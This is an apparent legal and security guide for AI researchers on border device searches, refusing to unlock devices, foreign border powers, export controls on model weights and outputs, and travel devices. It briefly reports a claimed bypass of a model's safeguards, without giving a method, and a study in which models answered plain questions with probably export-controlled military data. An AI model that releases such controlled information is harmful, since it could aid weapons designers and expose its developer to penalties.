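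At the 2025 rate, a company whose staff enter the United States 4,000 times a year can expect about one device search every two years, or more frequent searches if officers are already interested in its staff. *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, a guide for Chinese companies by the law firm Steptoe, reports that officers sent about 3 percent of travellers to secondary inspection for longer questioning. If all device searches happened during secondary inspection, officers searched roughly one device for every 230 people they sent there. CBP publishes no figures by profession, so nobody outside the government can say how often it searches AI researchers' devices.

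### Where the appeals courts disagree

The US Supreme Court has not decided whether the border exception covers the contents of a phone, so the rules depend on which regional federal appeals court, called a circuit, has jurisdiction where the search begins.

| Circuit and an airport in it | Main rulings | Manual search | Forensic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Boston) | *Alasaad*, 2021 | No suspicion needed | No warrant needed |
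| Second (New York JFK) | *Alisigwe*, 2026 | No suspicion needed | Left open |
| Fourth (Washington Dulles) | *Aigbekaen*, 2019; *Belmonte Cardozo*, 2026 | No suspicion needed | Suspicion of an offence linked to the purposes of border control; otherwise a warrant |
| Fifth (Dallas) | *Castillo* and *Malik*, 2023; *Anibowei*, 2025 | No suspicion needed | At most reasonable suspicion |
| Seventh (Chicago) | *Mendez*, 2024; *Eta*, 2026 | No suspicion needed | No warrant needed |
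| Ninth (San Francisco) | *Cano*, 2019 | No suspicion needed, but only to look for contraband | Reasonable suspicion, and only to look for contraband |
| Eleventh (Atlanta) | *Touset*, 2018 | No suspicion needed | No suspicion needed |

*Cano* gives travellers the most protection. Officers on the Mexican border had found cocaine in Manuel Cano's car, and one of them wrote down phone numbers and photographed messages from his phone. The Ninth Circuit ruled that this went too far, because officers without a warrant may look only for contraband on the phone itself, not for evidence of other crimes. The First Circuit rejected that limit in *Alasaad*, a challenge to the government's search policies by ten citizens and one permanent resident. *Touset* is the most permissive ruling, because the Eleventh Circuit saw no reason to require suspicion for a forensic search of a device when it requires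 none for searches of other property.

Rulings in 2026 have mostly favoured the government. In July the Seventh Circuit reaffirmed that officers may search a phone by hand without suspicion (Sati and Peck, 2026, *Your Phone Can Be Searched at the Border Without a Warrant*). The Fourth Circuit joined that view the same month but kept its stricter rule for forensic searches (*United States v. Belmonte Cardozo*, FindLaw). The Second Circuit followed in September, though one of the three judges on the panel agreed with the result but objected to calling such searches routine.

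The dispute centers on *Riley v. California*, a 2014 case in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The justices reasoned that a rule for physical objects does not automatically extend to digital data, and that searching a phone can reveal more than searching a house. Anibowei argues that the same reasoning applies at the border, and that searching phones there does little to keep illegal data out because a smuggler can store it online and download it after crossing. Most appeals courts reply that the government's interest is strongest at the border and that the border search exception has never depended on the kind of property a traveller carries.

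The point about online storage is more persuasive for small files than for large ones. The engineers in the Malaysian case reportedly carried their drives by plane because uploads were slow. An insider may also choose a portable drive because the employer monitors its network, and a border search could find that drive.

Seven circuits now allow all device searches at the border without a warrant, while the Fourth and Ninth require a warrant for some. As of late October 2026, the Supreme Court had not announced whether it would hear Anibowei's case.

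For AI developers in San Francisco, *Cano* leaves open whether unpublished code can be contraband, and no court seems to have answered that question. CBP's directive counts illicit transfers of export-controlled information as digital contraband. Reason's *Border Agents Can Lie to Search Your Phone* (2026) describes child sexual abuse images as one of the few kinds of data that the Ninth Circuit has recognised as contraband.

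A favourable ruling also helps a defendant more than it helps an employer, because most of these cases decide whether prosecutors may use what officers found. Excluding that evidence does little for a company whose research officers have already read. Courts can sometimes restrict further access. On 13 November 2026, 14 months after officers seized an immigration lawyer's phone, a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered officials to preserve its copied contents without looking at them while the case continues. According to ABA Journal's *Immigration agents' seizure of lawyer's phone at airport appears retaliatory, judge finds* (2026), she found it likely that officers had seized the phone in retaliation for the lawyer's public criticism of immigration policy.

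### What happens to someone who refuses

A US citizen who refuses to unlock a device will still get into the country, though perhaps hours late and without the device. Officers cannot hold a citizen indefinitely for refusing, according to Caltech's travel guidance, *Inspection of People and Baggage*.

Permanent residents have less security than citizens, and Caltech warns that officers may question their continued right to that status. Ending it normally takes a hearing before an immigration judge, but residents can also give it up by signing a form, so a resident who refuses to give access to a device should be careful about signing anything.

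Someone on a work or student visa risks the most, because a visa allows its holder to ask for entry but does not guarantee it. BNN Bloomberg's *Electronic device searches by U.S. border officials are on the rise* (2025) reports CBP's position that refusing access to a device does not automatically disqualify a foreign visitor but may count in the admission decision. An employee turned away at the airport may lose their job, and perhaps their home and their child's school place.

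Travellers who unlock their devices can also be refused entry. In March 2025 officers turned away a French scientist on his way to Houston after searching his phone and laptop. A French minister said they refused him over messages critical of the Trump administration. The Department of Homeland Security denied this and said he was carrying confidential information from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in breach of a non-disclosure agreement. Depending on which account is right, a researcher can be refused entry over private opinions or an employer's files.

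### Passcodes, fingerprints and faces

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling people to be witnesses against themselves. Courts generally treat a passcode as something a person knows, so forcing someone to reveal it resembles forced testimony. Prosecutors can sometimes overcome this protection if they already know what the device contains. Thubron explains in *Man arrested for allegedly wiping his Google Pixel before a CBP search* that many courts treat a fingerprint or face as a physical feature, like a blood sample, and allow officers to compel its use.

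That distinction is becoming less reliable, though neither of the two cases that show this arose at a border. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit allowed officers to use a parolee's thumb to unlock his phone, because the act required no thought. In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that a suspect's compelled unlocking of a phone with his thumb was testimony, because it showed that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it.

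An officer can unlock a phone with face recognition by holding it up to its owner's face, before anyone has time to discuss whether the law allows it. Switching the phone off before the checkpoint prevents this, because a phone normally asks for the passcode after a restart.

The Fifth Amendment gives an employer little protection. It covers only answers that could incriminate the person giving them, so a traveler cannot invoke it merely to keep a company's research secret. It also does not stop CBP from detaining a device that stays locked.

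### Lying to officers and wiping a phone

In January 2025, Samuel Tunick, an American activist, returned through Atlanta from a holiday in the Dominican Republic. Officers took him aside and eventually asked for access to his phone. Prosecutors say he gave them a passcode that erased it. Reason reports that the phone ran GrapheneOS, a security-focused operating system that lets users set such a code. In November 2025, a grand jury charged him with destroying property to prevent its seizure, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

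The officers had told Tunick they suspected him of possessing child sexual abuse material. *An airport search, a wiped phone and a potential test* (Lybrand, 2026) reports his lawyers' claim that the officers later admitted in court that they had no reason to suspect this. His lawyers want the judge to exclude the evidence from the search. Other lawyers doubt that wiping a phone can obstruct an investigation if officers had neither a warrant nor reasonable suspicion. The judge set a deadline in late October 2026 for the last preliminary filings, and Lybrand reported no trial date.

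Tunick would probably have avoided a felony charge by declining to unlock the phone, because no federal law clearly makes a bare refusal at the border a crime. Erasing data after officers have asked for it, however, can be a crime. A separate law, section 1519 of the federal criminal code, sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. It can apply before anyone has demanded the records, so an insider who learns of an FBI inquiry and wipes a laptop at home may commit that offence.

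Deleting files before a trip for ordinary security reasons is much safer. An expert quoted in Reason thought that travellers who do this would have a strong argument that they had no criminal intent to thwart an imminent search. A written company rule requiring the same preparation for every trip strengthens that argument, because it gives the employee an innocent reason that predates any contact with officers.

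It is also a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federal officer about something that matters, even when not under oath, and the penalty can be up to five years in prison. Brown Immigration Law's *CBP Electronic Device Searches* warns foreign nationals against misrepresenting facts to officials. A wilful lie to obtain entry can bar someone from the United States permanently unless the government grants a waiver. Officers, however, may mislead a traveller about the reason for a search, as Tunick's case appears to show.

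### A researcher returning to San Francisco

Suppose a researcher with a work visa lands in San Francisco after a conference in Europe. The researcher's locked company laptop has unpublished training code in a synchronised folder. An officer in secondary inspection asks for the passcode.

If the researcher unlocks the laptop, the officer can open the folder and photograph its contents. Some of that search may be unlawful under *Cano*, but the researcher can't realistically argue about contraband during the inspection, and the officer will already have seen the code by the time a court rules in the researcher's favor.

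Refusing to unlock the laptop might protect the code, since CBP may never get in if the laptop is switched off and has a strong passphrase. But the officer can detain the laptop for weeks, try to bypass the lock and weigh the refusal when deciding whether to admit the researcher. A company that relies on refusal is asking its foreign employees to risk their careers to protect its files, and many would reasonably give in after a few hours of questions. About three quarters of the devices searched belong to people who are not citizens, so the plan is least reliable for the staff most likely to be searched.

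A researcher whose trip and files are lawful still risks prosecution, and perhaps a lifelong immigration problem, by falsely claiming to have forgotten the passcode. Entering a code that wipes the laptop also risks the charge that Tunick faces.

Suppose instead that the company had kept the code on its servers, and the laptop held only the conference slides and some published papers, with no active logins. The researcher can unlock it and answer truthfully. Even if CBP copies the whole drive and keeps the laptop for 22 days, the only losses are the use of the laptop and an afternoon of the researcher's time. The researcher and the company can report the inspection and deal with the returned laptop without wondering which experiments an official has read about.

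Even with this arrangement, officers can ask about the research, and a personal phone may reveal colleagues' names and private messages. A blank device may also arouse suspicion. Reason notes that CBP can turn a foreigner away for carrying an empty phone. A laptop with ordinary trip material is easier to defend than an empty one when the traveler can honestly explain that the company keeps everything else on its servers.

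### The rules in other countries

Several other countries punish refusal more directly than the United States does. In Britain, Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000 lets officers at ports and airports question people to find out whether they are involved in terrorism, even without grounds for suspicion. The Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 created a similar power to question people about hostile activity on behalf of foreign states. Police can also serve a notice under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requiring someone to disclose an encryption key.

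| Place and power | Who may demand access | Suspicion needed | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Schedule 7 (terrorism) | Police and designated border officers | None | Up to 3 months in prison, a £2,500 fine or both |
| UK, 2019 Act (hostile state activity) | Police and designated border officers | None | Up to 3 months in prison, a £2,500 fine or both |
| UK, key-disclosure notice | Police and other agencies, usually with a judge's permission | Reasonable belief that the person has the key and that disclosure is necessary | Up to 2 years in prison, or 5 in national security cases |
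| China, 2024 state-security rules | State security officers, with approval from a city-level or higher office | A counter-espionage purpose, with no set level of suspicion | For obstruction, up to 10 days' detention and a 30,000 yuan fine; foreigners also risk expulsion |
| Hong Kong, 2026 national security rules | Police | Investigation of a national security offence | Up to 1 year in prison and a HK$100,000 fine |
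| Canada, Customs Act | Border services officers | By policy, several signs of a breach; courts in Alberta and Ontario have rejected searches without a threshold | Detention of the device; for hindering an officer, up to 12 months in prison and a C$25,000 fine |
| Australia, Customs Act | Border Force officers | None to examine a device | Detention of the device; prison only for defying a magistrate's order, up to 10 years in serious cases |

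British courts have enforced Schedule 7 against a citizen. Muhammad Rabbani, director of the campaign group CAGE, refused to give officers at Heathrow his passwords in 2016, saying that his devices held confidential material from a torture case. A court convicted him in 2017 and gave him a conditional discharge, meaning no punishment unless he offended again. The High Court upheld the conviction. For AI staff, the 2019 power is probably more relevant, because hostile activity includes acts for another state that threaten Britain's economic well-being in a way relevant to national security. An officer could use it to find out whether a researcher is passing secrets to a foreign government, even without suspecting that researcher of anything.

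China's rules, which implement its revised counter-espionage law, took effect in July 2024. In urgent cases, officers can inspect a device on the spot after showing identification. The Ministry of State Security said in 2024 that the rules do not authorise general checks of arriving passengers' phones. However, the written rules do not fully describe what happens at the border, since officials were already searching phones at the Xinjiang border in 2019, before these rules existed.

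In Hong Kong, giving false information in response to a demand carries up to three years in prison, more than refusing does. The rules apply to anyone in the territory, including passengers changing planes. Hong Kong adopted them in March 2026, so briefings written before then do not cover them, and companies should check the current law before each trip.

Canada's penalties look severe, but the best-known case ended in a C$500 fine. Alain Philippon refused to give officers in Halifax his phone passcode in 2015 and eventually pleaded guilty to hindering them. In Australia, a traveller can refuse an officer's request for a passcode without committing an offence, although the Border Force may keep the device for examination. Refusing is a crime at Heathrow, so a company that told all its staff to refuse everywhere would be telling some of them to break the law.

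## When does carrying or sharing AI technology count as an export?

A traveller can break export law even if no officer asks to see their laptop, nobody steals anything and their employer approves of everything they do. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. In these rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something, which can be in a file, a drawing or a spoken explanation.

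Most exports are legal without a licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An unlisted item normally needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or is intended for certain military or weapons uses. The list includes technology for making advanced AI chips, but no entry appears to cover training recipes for language models.

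The export rules don't cover published information, manuscripts submitted to an open conference in the hope of publication, or research results that scientists are free to publish. This exclusion covers little of what a frontier developer keeps secret, because it ends once a company decides to keep a result proprietary.

### Exports, re-exports and releases

Under the EAR, an export means sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner". A re-export means moving an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. A release means revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, either by letting that person inspect something or through a spoken or written exchange. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee or asylee.

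Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If an engineer was born in China, became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a visa, a release to that engineer counts as an export to Canada. If the engineer gets a green card, a colleague can share the technology with them without exporting anything. A release abroad to someone from a third country is a deemed re-export to that country.

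These definitions apply differently to a drive, a login and a conversation.

Carrying AI technology out of the country on a drive is an export when the traveller leaves, even if nobody else ever reads the drive. If the traveller then takes the drive from London to Singapore, that is a re-export. A country the traveller is only passing through does not count as the destination.

Suppose an employee logs in from a Paris hotel and opens chip designs stored on a server in California. Sending those files out of the United States is an export to France unless an exclusion applies. The employee's nationality matters too, because using a password to reveal technology "to yourself" requires the same permission as exporting it to you would. Giving the password to someone else also requires permission if the employee knows that it will lead to an unauthorised release.

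Travellers release the knowledge in their heads only when they share it, for example by talking with a foreign colleague. The researcher at the invented conference dinner released technology by discussing it with the friendly engineer. Training methods are not listed under the EAR, so this was probably lawful unless the engineer came from an embargoed country or worked for a blacklisted company. A conversation about how to manufacture an advanced AI chip could have needed a licence.

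If a stranger on a train glances at a screen, that does not necessarily count as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item may reveal nothing about the technology behind it. That reasoning would not apply to a legible page of source code.

### Encrypted files and work laptops

Three provisions let people travel with controlled files without applying for a licence. One excludes certain encrypted transfers from what counts as an export. The other two are licence exceptions, which permit exports under certain conditions.

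| Provision | What it covers | Main conditions | Where it does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exclusion | Unclassified technology and software that someone sends, carries or stores | End-to-end encryption to a federal standard or an equally effective one; no third party has the means to decrypt | Data intentionally stored in China or another country under a US arms embargo |
| Temporary exports (TMP) | An employer's equipment, software and technology | Employee keeps control of the device and protects its contents; return within a year | Equipment and software for Iran, North Korea and a few other countries; technology used for production or technical assistance abroad |
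| Baggage (BAG) | A traveller's own belongings, including technology for work | Personal use, protection against unauthorised access and return after the trip | Company laptops; technology carried by anyone who is not a US person |

The encryption exclusion covers data only while it stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, who may be the same person. An employee can therefore carry an encrypted drive to Paris without exporting its contents. The exclusion's protection is less clear once the employee opens the files there, so a company with listed technology would be safer if it also met the conditions for temporary exports.

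This exclusion is hard to rely on in China. Data in transit over the internet does not count as stored, but files on a laptop during a week in Beijing might. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. A traveller who gives an officer the passcode also gives a third party the means to decrypt the files, and the exclusion makes no exception for doing so under pressure.

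BIS's *§ 740.9 Temporary imports, exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) (TMP)* requires an employee travelling with a company laptop to keep equipment and software under "effective control", which the regulations define as physical possession or storage in a secure place such as a hotel safe. A laptop left on a hotel desk does not clearly qualify, and Export Law Blog raises the same doubt about one in checked luggage. For technology, the section calls for precautions such as encryption, passwords and secure connections.

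A foreign employee may export technology under the temporary-export exception only if the employee is already allowed to receive it and works directly for the American company, not for its foreign subsidiary. BIS's *§ 740.14 Baggage (BAG)*, by contrast, does not allow foreign staff to take controlled technology abroad on their own laptops, although it does allow them to take ordinary personal belongings.

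Stony Brook University's *Tools of the Trade* warns its researchers that the laptop exception is not automatic. It adds that data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the separate American rules for military technology, always needs a licence to be taken abroad. Someone therefore has to know what is on the laptop before the trip, which is difficult if its owner has synchronised years of work to it.

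### The first control on weights

No entry on the control list covered model weights until 13 January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations. It required a licence for every destination, and BIS would refuse applications by default for all but a list of favoured countries.

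The entry did not cover the architecture or supporting code. It also excluded published weights and closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful published model. The control would therefore have loosened automatically as developers published larger models. When BIS issued the rule, it thought no existing model met the criteria but expected some to do so soon.

The rule also reached weights trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would need an American licence to transfer its own model to another company inside China. In principle, this would also have applied to the model that Chinese engineers reportedly carried home from Malaysia that spring, but that model was almost certainly too small. If each of the 300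 rented servers held eight chips, and each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching the threshold would have taken

$$\frac{10^{26}}{300 \times 8 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or more than three years.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, saying that it stifled American innovation. BIS stopped enforcing it but did not formally remove it until November 2026. The licence requirement for ECCN 4E091 therefore stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the government said it would not enforce it.

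### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

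Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees, including those in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off both models for all customers within hours. The January 2025 rule was more lenient towards foreign staff because it exempted releases of weights to permanent, regular employees from licensing.

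The dispute began with a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The letter did not explain the government's concern.

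Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world and to models that had not previously been under export restrictions.

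Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence for items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Because the second ground concerns particular countries, it is an odd basis for restricting an employee from Canada or France.

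It was harder to settle whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on the server. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it.

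Harvard Law Review considers an argument in the government's favour, that access to a model may eventually give away much of what its weights contain. A rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the EAR exempts the release of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to a foreign person in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make that release a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's replies one.

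Export controls apply more clearly to the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control, since whoever receives them has the technology. A control on weights alone would barely affect customers, but it would affect foreign employees who work directly with the weights. He warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government. How weights should be classified is also unsettled. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that governments may control AI models as either software or technology. If a court treated weights as a kind of object code, showing them to a foreign colleague in California would not be a deemed export, but flying abroad with them would still be an export.

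Commerce partly relaxed the order on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to access Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic therefore needed no licence to use Mythos 5 but still needed one to use Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards.

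Commerce lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order had lasted 18 days. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but no court appears to have decided the question. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

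### The rules in December 2026

A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091. With the June order also gone, no entry on the control list appears to cover model weights as such. An American developer could probably send unpublished weights to its own London office without a licence, but it would need one to send them to Iran, a blacklisted company or a Chinese military intelligence service. Commerce can also send another letter at any time, so the rules might change while a researcher is on a flight.

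The November rule concerns access to chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the covered items as advanced chips, the servers that contain them and associated software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use these items to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

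Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so 760 of them reach the limit. If each of the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s, together they would have scored about 38 million, more than three times the limit. Anyone supplying them for the same purpose today would need a licence, and the rule separately requires one for most shipments of such chips to Malaysia. But the rule does not cover carrying the finished model home, as the engineers did in a suitcase.

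The rule comes closest to regulating models where it covers the computing power used to train or supply them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence may be needed if a data centre's customer uses the chips to provide a model to a Chinese company, even if the customer is not Chinese. This requirement applies to the hardware and its use, so an employee who carries weights abroad does not trigger it.

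BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to that guidance and notes that BIS had supported the unpassed bill on remote access. The agency has twice in one year acted as though it already had the power to control remote access. Its new position on chips does not legally extend to models, but it makes another attempt to control access to models more likely. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

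### When a model's answer is controlled technology

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that a model's answers may count as exports even if its weights never leave the developer's building. Export law defines controlled information by its content, so a design for a missile guidance system falls under the same rules whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. Sending that design to a user in another country is an export.

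Khawam and Schnabel think the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access, because it decides who can use the system and with what safeguards. The user is the recipient. The company could still be liable if the user tricked the model, since civil penalties do not depend on fault.

Published information is exempt, and models learn largely from public text. The two authors argue that a model's answers can still fall outside the exemption, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a private reply to one user is not a publication. To decide whether a particular answer qualifies for the exemption, an expert would have to compare it with the existing literature, which no company can do for millions of conversations.

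The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to defeat their safeguards. Every model produced information that an expert thought would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so it did not establish that they were accurate. The test shows that there is a legal problem, but it does not measure how much the answers would help a weapons designer.

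Harvard Law Review points out that this theory would not easily have justified the June order. The order named whole models and did not identify any controlled information in their answers. Restricting everyone who might someday elicit such an answer would restrict potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

The argument applies inside AI companies, where staff often use models before the company has added all the safeguards of the public version. If a foreign employee in San Francisco asks such a model a question and gets export-controlled chip-making instructions, the company may have made a deemed export to the employee's home country. If an employee asks the same question from a hotel abroad, the answer may be an ordinary export.

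### Technology control plans

Companies that handle controlled technology usually manage these risks with a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may see which material and how the company enforces that. Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors have used such plans for years. For an AI developer, Khawam and Schnabel would include six elements:

- logs of how staff use internal models
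- screening of personnel
- security for accounts and digital files
- physical security for buildings and equipment
- training in export rules
- regular audits

The logs are the least familiar element, because older kinds of companies kept controlled information in documents that they could label in advance. A model can generate such information on request, so the company must be able to check afterwards what it produced and for whom. The logs would themselves contain sensitive material and need protection. In a later article, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) favour such vetting over excluding foreign staff.

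An overseas office that lawfully receives listed technology would make a deemed re-export by sharing it with an employee from a third country, such as an Indian employee in a London office. BIS waives the licence requirement in several situations. In one, the office must have a security plan, a non-disclosure agreement with the employee and a screening process for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries.

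Regular travel to such a country counts as a substantive contact, as do a home or continuing business relationships there. Nationality alone does not rule an employee out, but BIS presumes that an employee with substantive contacts with people from China poses a risk of passing the technology on, unless it decides otherwise. An engineer who visits family in Shanghai every year could complicate the office's use of the waiver without having done anything wrong. The office must keep its screening records for at least five years, so it needs to ask staff about their travel and record their answers.

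### Leaving China with technology

A researcher who flies from Beijing to San Francisco with controlled technical data may break Chinese law. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers transfers of controlled items, including technical data, out of the country. It also applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide such items to foreigners, which resembles the American deemed export rule. A Chinese engineer who shares controlled data with a foreign visitor at a meeting in Beijing may therefore be exporting it.

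China keeps a separate catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. In 2020 it added several AI techniques, including methods for recommending content based on users' data. Many lawyers saw this as a way to give Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok. The entries are broad, so a researcher may find it hard to tell whether they cover a particular training method.

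China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, is even vaguer. It covers secrets in science, technology and economic development, and prohibits people from carrying state secrets abroad without approval. Staff in posts with access to secrets need permission to travel, and restrictions continue for a period after they leave. An engineer who worked on a government-backed AI project may therefore be unable to take a job overseas immediately, even if they take no files.

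In China, illegally providing state secrets to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can bring a life sentence or death. Since 2021, China has also had an offence of providing trade secrets to foreigners, which carries up to five years in prison in ordinary cases and more in serious ones. A Chinese citizen who breaks the technology-export rules may also be banned from leaving the country.

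American and Chinese law can both restrict what the same person shares. A Chinese citizen who works for an American developer and previously worked for a Chinese one may need American permission to discuss some of their current work in Beijing, and Chinese permission to use some of their earlier work in California. The EAR state expressly that complying with one country's law gives no protection under the other's.

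### Knowing and unknowing breaches

In the United States, an honest mistake can still lead to a civil penalty. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. It is unclear what value the government would use for weights that nobody has sold. BIS may also bar the offender from exporting, which could hurt an AI developer with foreign customers far more than the fine.

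A violation is a crime only if it is wilful, which generally means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An individual can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Suppose an engineer flies to Shanghai with a synchronised folder, having forgotten that it contains listed chip designs. The company and the engineer may face civil penalties, though voluntary disclosure can reduce them. If the company's lawyers had told the engineer that the trip needed a licence and the engineer took the folder anyway, prosecutors could bring criminal charges.

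A traveller who suspects a problem but avoids asking falls between these cases. Several export rules apply only to someone who acts with "knowledge", which the EAR define to include awareness that something is highly probable. An employee who gives a login to a former colleague in China without checking what it gives access to could have such knowledge. Prosecutors would still have to prove wilfulness for a criminal conviction, but the employee's decision not to check could help them do so.

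## What should a researcher travel with?

An engineer who takes a laptop abroad with a forgotten folder of chip designs on it can breach export law, and a border officer can copy the folder. Leaving the files at home avoids both risks, so the usual advice is to carry as little as possible. Employers follow this advice by issuing a travel device, which is a laptop or phone that they load with only what one trip needs and inspect or wipe afterwards.

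The advice covers access as well as files, because a laptop with no documents on it can still hold a password to the company's code. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Device security for travel and telework abroad* recommends removing stored passwords for every service the traveller won't need. How long a login lasts also matters, because a thief has more chances to use one that works for a week than one that works for an hour.

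### Who gets a travel device

NIST, the American standards institute, covers travel devices in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. Under control CM-2(7), an organisation issues specially configured equipment to people going to places it considers a significant risk, and applies further controls when they return. Each organisation decides which places, settings and controls to specify. NIST's examples for the outward trip are a sanitised hard drive (one from which nobody can recover earlier files), few applications and stricter settings. Its examples for the return are checking the device for signs of physical tampering, purging the drive and reinstalling its software from a standard copy.

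SP 800-171 Revision 3, which NIST published in May 2024 for contractors and others that hold sensitive government information, contains almost the same requirement (03.04.12). Neither document binds an AI developer just for having valuable secrets, but a developer with government contracts may have to follow one of them.

Both NIST controls depend on the destination, which is a poor guide to the risk for AI researchers. GRU officers are accused of hacking anti-doping officials in Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne, and few employers would list Brazil or Switzerland as hostile. The Canadian guidance first considers whether the traveller or the event is high-profile. It recommends that the employer issue a travel device if either is, or if the country is not low-threat. Under this guidance, people who work with valuable information are likely targets, and global conferences are high-profile events.

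The NSF SECURE Center's *Travel Resource Guide* (2026), from a research-security centre funded by the US National Science Foundation, has a similar rule that anyone who works on critical and emerging technologies should use its high-risk checklist, wherever they are going. The US government counts AI among those technologies. This is the better rule for a frontier developer, because a spy who wants a particular researcher's knowledge can travel to wherever the conference is held.

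### Four set-ups

| Set-up | If someone seizes it | If someone copies it | If someone tampers with it | Work still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work device | No company property to lose | Nothing | Nothing | Meeting people, giving a talk from the host's computer |
| Offline laptop with slides only | The laptop and the slides | The slides and any notes from the trip | Whatever the owner types or says near it | Presenting, editing slides, reading saved papers |
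| Clean laptop with limited remote access | The laptop, and perhaps a login until the company cancels it | A few temporary files and perhaps a working login | Everything the owner types or opens during a remote session | Email, calendar and selected documents |
| Normal work laptop | Local files, if the attacker can unlock it, and the owner's means of working | Synchronised folders, old email, chat history and stored logins | All of these, plus whatever the owner opens after coming home | Almost everything |

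Travelling without a work device is practical for a researcher who is only giving a talk. They can send the slides to the organisers in advance, since the audience will see them anyway.

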